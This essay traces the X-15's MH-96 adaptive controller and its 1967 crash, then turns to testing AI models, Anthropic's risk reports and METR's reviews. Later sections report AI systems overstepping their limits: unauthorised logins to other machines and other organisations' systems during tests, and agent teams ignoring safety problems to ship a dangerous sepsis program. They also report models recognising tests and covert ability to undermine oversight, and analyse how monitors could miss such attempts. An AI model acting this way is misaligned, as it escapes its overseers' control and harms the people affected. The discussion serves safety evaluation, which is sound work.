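### From the simulator to 65 flights

Engineers had studied the MH-96's design on analog computers and flown a similar system on an F-101 fighter. They found new problems when they connected the MH-96 to a simulator that contained the X-15's real cables, linkages and hydraulics.

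The X-15's linkages had much more slack than the F-101's. During a simulated reentry, the control surfaces became effective again while the gain was still at its maximum. The loop didn't respond until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and then the pilot's stick shook. The engineers slowed the servos to match the control surfaces, which could move at most 26 degrees per second, and made the gain fall faster.

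Sharp stick movements caused the opposite problem by lowering the gain, which could switch off the thrusters, so the engineers added a filter and changed the switching rule. Another filter, which they needed to block a vibration of the tail, delayed the signal and caused limit cycles, so they shifted the whole range of gains downward. Even in the modified system, after a large command the servos could call for faster movement than the surfaces could make, and the aircraft then stopped following the model.

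The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961. The first seven flights were its acceptance test. By the fifth, the engineers had fixed every fault they knew of or suspected, and they used the last three for the formal demonstration. The system met all its performance requirements. Nine pilots then flew it on 58 more flights.

The MH-96's parts were reliable. Only two lasting failures affected its performance in 65 flights, and pilots noticed just one. Technicians found eight more failures on the ground. Above the atmosphere and during reentry, pilots preferred the MH-96 to the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s, but they rated the two kinds about equally in the rest of the flight.

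The gain changer was less exact than its rule suggests. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements all contained some of the frequency it measured, so the gain was often too low. At other times slack left it too high. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a paper for a 1968 symposium, the NASA engineers Thompson and Welsh say such errors were the norm. Pilots usually couldn't feel these errors.

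### How a large command hid the oscillation

The dangerous error came from saturation, which occurs when a signal reaches the largest value the electronics can carry. Suppose the limit is 10 volts and an oscillation moves the signal up and down by 1 volt. With a command of 5 volts, the signal swings between 4 and 6, and the gain changer can measure the swing. With a command of 15 volts, the signal should swing between 14 and 16, but the electronics deliver a constant 10. No oscillation reaches the gain changer, so it raises the gain.

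Once the gain passed the critical value, the real oscillation grew until the servos reached their maximum speed. A surface limited to 26 degrees per second can follow a smooth swing of 10 degrees to either side only if each cycle takes at least

2π × 10 ÷ 26 = 2.4 seconds

In a faster swing the surface falls behind its command, and the extra lag helps to keep the oscillation going.

On the X-15 this also affected roll. The two halves of the horizontal tail moved together to control pitch and in opposite directions to control roll. When pitch commands were already moving them at full speed, they could not also respond to roll commands. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. In one, the loss of control began with a modest pitch command and some simultaneous roll. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the critical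 value, so even a small command could saturate the electronics.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off that day on the MH-96's 65th flight, with a planned height of 250,000 feet. A pod on the right wing carried an experiment with a commercial electric motor. NASA (2015) explains that the experiment had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, and that its designers did not know the motor contained a high-voltage part, which could arc in thin air. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the times of the main events:

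| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor arcs at about 90,000 feet and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to direct control of the thrusters |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The spin ends and leaves the aircraft diving upside down |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

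The electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gain down and slowed its return. Lower in the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft flew acceptably even at minimum gain. But in space the low gain kept the automatic thrusters off most of the time, and Adams had no light or dial to show this. According to Thompson and Welsh, by bad luck the thrusters had just come back on each time Adams was due to make a particular manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

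The aircraft was meanwhile drifting off its heading. When Adams took over the thrusters by hand, he turned it further the wrong way. Barshi and colleagues point out that his main attitude instrument had two modes, and that his control movements matched the mode that was not selected. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it began to spin while travelling at nearly five times the speed of sound. The ground controller had told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin. The accident board later recommended a heading display for the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

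Adams's control movements and the aircraft's own stability stopped the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then, large commands and fast rotation had kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and every gain had reached its maximum. The air is about 17 times as dense at 60,000 feet as at 120,000 feet, so the gains needed to fall steeply during the descent, but they stayed high. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed, taking about 0.8 seconds each way, and Adams had no effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet. Orr, Statler and Barshi explain in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) that the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either in the breakup or when the wreckage hit the ground.

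### How far the adaptive element was to blame

Later accounts agree that an oscillation involving the MH-96 prevented recovery after the spin, but they explain the oscillation differently. NASA's 1971 report attributes much of the problem to how engineers had attached the MH-96 to an existing aircraft. The pilot could make larger commands through the old mechanical linkage than the electronics could handle, and pitch and roll shared control surfaces.

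Thompson and Welsh accept these points and think that purely electrical controls, faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such compromises. This seems right, since one of the system's selling points was that its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft.

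They are less convincing when they call the combination of conditions unique. The start of the accident was unusual, but two earlier flights had already shown saturation, excessive gain and a loss of roll control. Counting the last flight, this happened on 3 flights out of 65. If every flight had the same chance of producing it, the chance of seven acceptance flights without it is

(62/65)⁷ = 0.72

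The acceptance test could therefore easily have missed a fault that turned up about once in 22 flights.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, look for the cause of the crash in how the controller and the aircraft interacted. They propose a modern replacement controller, designed with a Lyapunov function, that accounts for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation in which the right tail surface suddenly loses 80% of its effectiveness. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifts off its heading, dives, spins and falls into a limit cycle, while with the modern controller it completes the flight.

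The 80% loss is an assumption, though. The flight data that Thompson and Welsh describe show electrical noise changing the gain and switching off the thrusters, but no comparable loss at one surface. The simulation also used an automatic controller in place of Adams, and it did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the flight or the recovery from the spin. The simulation is good evidence that the newer design copes better with a damaged control surface, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers.

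*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a review by NASA's engineering safety centre, describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues, members of the same team, spread the responsibility widely. In their account, managers had not required tests of the experiment at altitude, and ground controllers did not end the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Yet they attribute the breakup itself to loads from oscillations that the MH-96 induced.

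The electrical fault started the trouble, and the gain changer made it worse twice, first by lowering the gain in space, which switched off the thrusters, and then by leaving the gain at its maximum in the dive. The other two X-15s could not have failed in either way because they had no automatic gain or automatic thrusters. Nobody knows whether Adams could have saved one of them after such a spin.

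### Why a margin at one moment is not enough

Gain and phase margins do not settle the argument, because the MH-96 was designed to work with almost no gain margin. A 6 dB requirement would have ruled it out on every flight, including the many that went well.

There is a more general difficulty. A stability margin describes a loop whose settings stay the same, and a loop can be stable at each of its settings but unstable while it changes between them. Take two invented settings for a controller with a heading error and a turn-rate error:

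- Setting A makes the new heading error twice the old rate error, and the new rate error zero.
- Setting B makes the new rate error twice the old heading error, and the new heading error zero.

With either setting alone, both errors vanish within two steps. But if the controller starts with a rate error of 1 and alternates between the settings, beginning with A, the heading error becomes 2, then the rate error becomes 4, then the heading error becomes 8. A tester who checked each setting separately would miss this growth.

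*Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) separates the period when a controller is still adapting from the period after it has settled. Ordinary margins apply only after it has settled. But controllers adapt mostly during demanding manoeuvres, when large disturbances are also more likely, so testers most need a margin while the controller is adapting. Dydek calculates substitute margins for that period numerically.

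NASA explained the X-15's limit cycle with describing-function analysis, which is older than the aircraft and relies on the same kind of sine-wave approximation as Seaberg's plots. Orr warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the case.

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that sent the uncrewed Artemis I mission toward the moon in November 2022, has an adaptive controller designed to avoid the MH-96's weakness. Like the MH-96, it lowers the gain when it detects oscillation, but it doesn't keep raising the gain to the point of oscillation. When nothing is wrong, the gain drifts back to the value the designers chose. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early version could at most halve or double that value, which matches a 6 dB margin.

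Such limits make the controller much easier to test. Engineers checked the rocket's stability with the gain held at each end of its range, then used a separate method to check whether changes within the range could destabilise it. They learned little from ordinary simulations, because the conventional controller worked so well that the adaptive part hardly acted, so they devised extreme cases that forced it to act. They also flew 95 rocket-like trajectories on an F/A-18 fighter. On Artemis I the gain mostly stayed within 10% of its normal value, so the launch is better evidence that the adaptive part does no harm than that it can rescue a failing rocket.

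### A neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s NASA tested a modified F-15 whose controller was closer to today's learned systems. A small neural network added corrections to a conventional controller and kept learning in flight. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes the pitch network as essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. The system could update the weights 80 times a second, but only when the aircraft's response strayed far enough from the desired one. Fixed limits kept the weights from growing too large.

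To imitate damage, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing the movement of its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones. An aircraft like this needs a minimum gain to stay under control, so the gain margin here is how far the gain can fall before reaching that minimum.

| Severity of the simulated damage | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Tolerable fall in gain, network on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
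|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| 1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| 1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| 1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The network clearly helped, most of all with the worst damage in the table. But Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their average values over the test, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons using weights from other moments suggested the approximation was reasonable.

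However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the frequency sweep at a severity of 1.5, and one reached its limit. The loop gain rose, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. The sweep was also training data, so measuring the margin had changed the controller. The network did not measure its own stability, so it would keep reducing the margin to match the desired response more closely until oscillations began.

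Simpler learning rules are one possible answer. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues flew three adaptive designs of different complexity for NASA. The simplest had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll.

### Updating the weights after release

A developer who keeps training a released system changes it much as the F-15's network changed, though usually in larger, less frequent steps. Results from the old weights apply to the new ones only if someone can bound how much the outputs have changed. Small changes to the weights don't guarantee small changes in the outputs, because training adjusts the weights together toward an objective. The effects can therefore add up instead of mostly cancelling, as they can when an attacker alters an image.

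Tests of a runtime monitor and its backup remain valid. NASA could also test its rocket across the whole permitted range of one gain, but nobody can do the same for thousands of weights.

Regulators have therefore focused on how updates are made. Since 2022, American law has allowed the maker of a medical device to get planned changes approved in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on this for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Updates that stay within the plan need no new application. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. European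 aviation rules are stricter for now, because EASA accepts only networks that finish training before they fly.

An approved procedure is only as good as its tests. Suppose the tests miss a harmful update 5% of the time. Over 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The plan also needs a supply of fresh test data, so that later updates don't overfit the old ones.

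### Memory that builds up in use

Many AI assistants store notes about their users and past tasks, then add them to later inputs. The weights and their checksum don't change, but two copies of the same system can respond differently to the same request. The MH-96's gain was a very small memory of this kind, a single number per axis that depended on recent flight. Even so, the harmful combination of a high gain and a large command was easy to miss in seven flights. An assistant with twenty notes, each either present or absent, has more than a million possible combinations of notes.

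Testing a system with an empty memory shows only how it behaves in that state. Clearing its stored notes returns it to that state but loses whatever was useful in them. Testers can also copy memories from long use, with the users' permission, and rerun the standard tests with those loaded. Limiting how much the system stores, or how long it keeps it, makes the copied memories more representative.

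Change-control rules mostly cover changes that developers make, and they rarely require a new test when a system has accumulated notes. If a high-risk system continues to learn, the AI Act requires its provider to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs, but it is unclear whether storing notes counts as learning.

### Replacing the model

When a new version replaces the old one, earlier results apply only as far as a comparison of the two supports them. A better average score isn't enough. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 960, the new version may have corrected 30 errors and made 20 new ones, and those 20 could include the cases a particular customer depends on.

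A company that uses a model over the internet may not know that the model has changed. The provider may reassign the model's name to a newer version, and the company's tests then describe a model it no longer uses. Many providers offer dated versions that stay fixed, but eventually withdraw them.

Older industries have rules for this kind of change. In American aviation, a change to an approved design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or any other aspect of airworthiness. Major changes need fuller approval. A United Nations regulation on vehicle software, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to track software versions and check whether an update affects any system that regulators have approved. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice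 for general-purpose models commit to updating a model's safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold.

Under all these rules, the developer usually makes the first judgment about whether a change matters. After retraining a network, the developer has to rerun the tests to judge whether the change was large enough to require retesting.

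## Testing general-purpose AI models

A developer who retrains a runway-finding network can rerun the old tests because the task has not changed. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can draft a letter, explain a blood test or repair a company's software with the same weights, so a tester has to choose which tasks to test before deciding what a good result would be.

### A gun order and a software repair

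In the Mark 1's first test problem, the crew set 17 values, and a gun bearing of 348°22′ on the dial was 3 minutes of arc from the correct answer. For comparison, the owner of an online shop might ask an AI agent to stop the shop's software from charging some customers twice. An agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files, running programs and using the results to choose its next step.

The Mark 1's inputs had known limits, some set by mechanical stops. The agent's inputs are the owner's request, every file it opens and all the output it gets back from the programs it runs. A request of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10⁸⁰ combinations. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the sensible ones, so an operational design domain like the one for an aircraft system is very hard to write. The agent also changes its later inputs by editing files that it then reads.

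The gun had one correct bearing, but there are many acceptable ways to repair the shop's software. The agent could disable the payment button after the first click, or make the server reject a repeated payment. A bad repair might remove the second charge from the receipt but still take the money, and automatic tests that check only receipts would accept it. The Mark 1's equations specified every answer, but nobody has written a full specification of what a general-purpose model should do. Developers publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want, but applying them takes judgment, and careful testers may disagree.

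Engineers could identify an autopilot's worst command and test it, but the agent's worst action depends on what it can access. In this shop, it might delete the order history or expose customers' card numbers. It might also do something unrelated to the request. OpenAI describes an internal case in which a model found that a resource was missing and started logging in to other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to machines that belonged to other employees, but failed. OpenAI judged the incident to be low severity.

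Finally, the Mark 1's 3 minutes of arc meant a miss of about 7 yards, which an engineer could combine with the other errors. Failed repairs don't have a common unit. The usual score counts each one as a single failure, whether it misspells a label or destroys a database. Putting a price on each failure helps less than one might hope. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $100 to put right and the other costs $1 million:

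average cost = (99 × 100 + 1,000,000) ÷ 100 = $10,099

A tester who examines 100 failures has a 37% chance of seeing no expensive ones, and would then estimate the average cost at $100.

### Tests of what a model can do

Much of the testing of general-purpose models in 2026 measures capability, meaning what a model can do. Safety testers often hope the model will fail, because a model that can't carry out a dangerous task is safe in that respect however it behaves. But a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and if a model succeeds at everything, the tester doesn't learn where its abilities end.

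METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran into this limit in June. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. Based on all its evidence, METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in open-ended research it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

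METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Half the time is a reasonable standard for comparing models and a poor one for trusting them. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 99% of tasks only if they were no longer than

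27 × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.39 hours

or about 23 minutes. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, so a customer who needs 99% has to measure it directly.

Outside testers also depend heavily on the developer. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Many benchmark scores give a better picture than one, but any score may be too high if the answers leaked into the training data.

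### Looking for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other models try to make a model misbehave. It resembles the runaway test, except that testers have to search for the worst case instead of working it out from a diagram.

A search that finds nothing new is some evidence that little remains to be found. I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War, devised a way to estimate how much. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and sort the failures into kinds, and 12 of these kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is then about

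12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

The estimate assumes that later attempts resemble the earlier ones, and a determined attacker has every reason to try something different.

The tests themselves can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The Navy's crews did not have this problem because the Mark 1 wasn't connected to loaded guns while it worked a test problem.

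Testers can reuse a known failure as a test. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved at the company, and added a new monitoring system. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This shows progress against known failures, much as a mechanic's retest showed that he had fixed a known fault.

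Models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. Gear-driven computers did not have this problem. The Mark 1's outputs depended only on the positions of its shafts, and a crew setting up a test problem moved the shafts to the same positions a real target would have. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that test recognition might weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved.

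### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Test scores alone are not a judgment of safety, so some developers now write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, with evidence for each step. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), an early document of this kind, concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

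A much longer version followed in August 2026. By then the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It describes eight ways this could happen and mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July.

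The argument treats several kinds of misalignment separately. For each kind,

risk = chance that the model has it × harm if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that the model has it | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
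| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Low for these two factors together | | Low |

This takes the same form as the calculation for automatic landing, but engineers there multiplied measured failure rates, while the entries here are words such as "low". Two "low" entries multiply to one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a million if it means one in a thousand.

Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence for these entries. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, had not shown severe misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained some models to misbehave, the results were not subtle, so Anthropic expected to notice anything similar. It also tested each model for unwanted behaviour in an alignment assessment. The evidence from earlier models resembles Downer's argument about airliners, which works only when designs change little. Anthropic acknowledges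 that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Monitoring supplies the last factor. Automated systems review what models do inside the company, and Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them where monitors could see. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, half of them in monitored places, and the monitors catch 40% of those. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of discovery:

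chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 89%

The monitors have only a 20% chance of catching a single attempt, which matters most when the harm can't be undone. The 89% figure for ten attempts also assumes that the chances of catching each one are independent. If the monitors have a blind spot for this kind of behaviour, they may miss all ten. Monitoring has also had gaps in coverage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz lists among the document's disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

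Much of the case depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that claim is wrong, a clean record is weaker evidence that a model behaves well, and the monitors are less likely to stop a model that behaves badly. Strong covert capabilities would therefore increase both risks, much as a single cause could disable all three of the Trident's channels.

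An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 1% and the chance that nobody stops it is 10%, which gives one in 1,000. Now allow a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case the two figures become 20% and 90%:

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.00995

The risk is now about one in 100, ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case.

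### Why METR agreed but was not convinced

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the misalignment risk as of July was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

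Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the evidence for it is consistent. Newport's depth recorder would have shown the set depth whether a torpedo ran true or 10 feet too deep, so its readings were worthless even for a torpedo that ran true. An assessment can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 9 to 1. A method that gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high, changes the odds to

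9 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 10.7 to 1

or about 91%. The reader was nearly as confident before the assessment as after it.

METR's reason for agreeing also has a weakness, because it depends on abilities that nobody has bounded by testing. In June, METR's hardest software tasks had failed to set an upper limit on Mythos 5, one of the models in question. Its judgment is still reasonable, since carrying out a catastrophe undetected is harder than finishing those tasks, and METR had seen the model make telling mistakes. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and the argument from limited capability will have to be replaced by one based on safeguards and alignment, the part that METR found unconvincing.

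METR had earlier reached a similar split verdict on the February 2026 version of the report, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. That argument rested largely on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Its March review, METR (2026), had likewise drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident, which is a shorter version of the service experience that airlines relied on.

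### How independent the outside reviewers are

METR's reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. It removed nothing from the review, and METR made only small changes after hearing its comments. Readers still have to trust that this arrangement didn't make the reviewers more cautious.

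Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's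 early warning threshold.

Outside review is spreading beyond one company. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

### One agent and a team of nine

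Companies now use teams of agents for work that one agent used to do. A team of well-behaved agents can still perform badly as a whole, just as a Mark 1 with good parts could. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

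(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had one manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

| Model | Change in share caught, team compared with one agent (percentage points) | Extra cases missed, out of 28 |
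|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | 17 |

On this task the more capable models had larger gaps, but on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even of a team on a different task.

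The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program for safety problems. When they noticed one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Developers normally want an agent to keep to its assigned task, so each coder could follow its instructions sensibly while the team produced a dangerous program.

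Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Teams set up this way behaved much like single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, used the single agent's choice between lives and money as the standard, and had a language model classify the agents' actions in the transcripts. These limitations do not account for the 59-point gap. A different team structure might produce a smaller or larger gap, and nobody has equations for calculating how a team of agents will act, so there is reason to test the team that will do the work.

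### How much evidence is enough

For many uses, broad testing of behaviour is enough if something limits the damage from mistakes. When a person reads every letter a model drafts, an error does little harm, and a few thousand test letters can show that errors are rare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies similar reasoning to greater dangers. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a "High" level of a dangerous capability, and if it has, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from released models and, in some cases, from models that only the company uses.

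Limits on use protect people only while the limits are working. The Next Web reports that over eleven months ending in April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. An AI company can check its filters and permissions as routinely as crews checked an autopilot before a flight.

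Others argue that no amount of behavioural testing is enough, and that testers need access to a model's internals. Two models can give the same answers on every test and behave differently on other inputs, much as a program that fails only on odd numbers passes every test on even ones. If a model recognises tests, more tests of the same sort may not help. This is a strong argument against relying on behaviour alone where a single failure could be catastrophic, but interpretability tools are still too unreliable to fill the gap. For now, internal evidence is most useful as a second check, to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the behavioural tests do.

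A stricter proposal is to certify general-purpose models only for named uses, which gives testers much of what analog testers had. If a hospital wants a model only to list the drugs and doses in discharge letters, testers can collect letters from that hospital, compare each list with the prescription records, and count wrong doses separately from misspelled names. They can also name a worst case, such as a tenfold overdose, and guard against it. Aviation regulators similarly approve equipment for its intended function.

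Certifying a general model only for named uses means people lose its other uses, which are much of the reason to build one. The hospital also has to enforce the limit, because the certified model can still write software or give legal advice if someone asks. These drawbacks seem acceptable in medicine, aviation and other fields where a wrong answer can kill someone. But certification for named uses would do little about the danger described in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, because the models in question work inside the company that built them, on whatever its researchers need that day.
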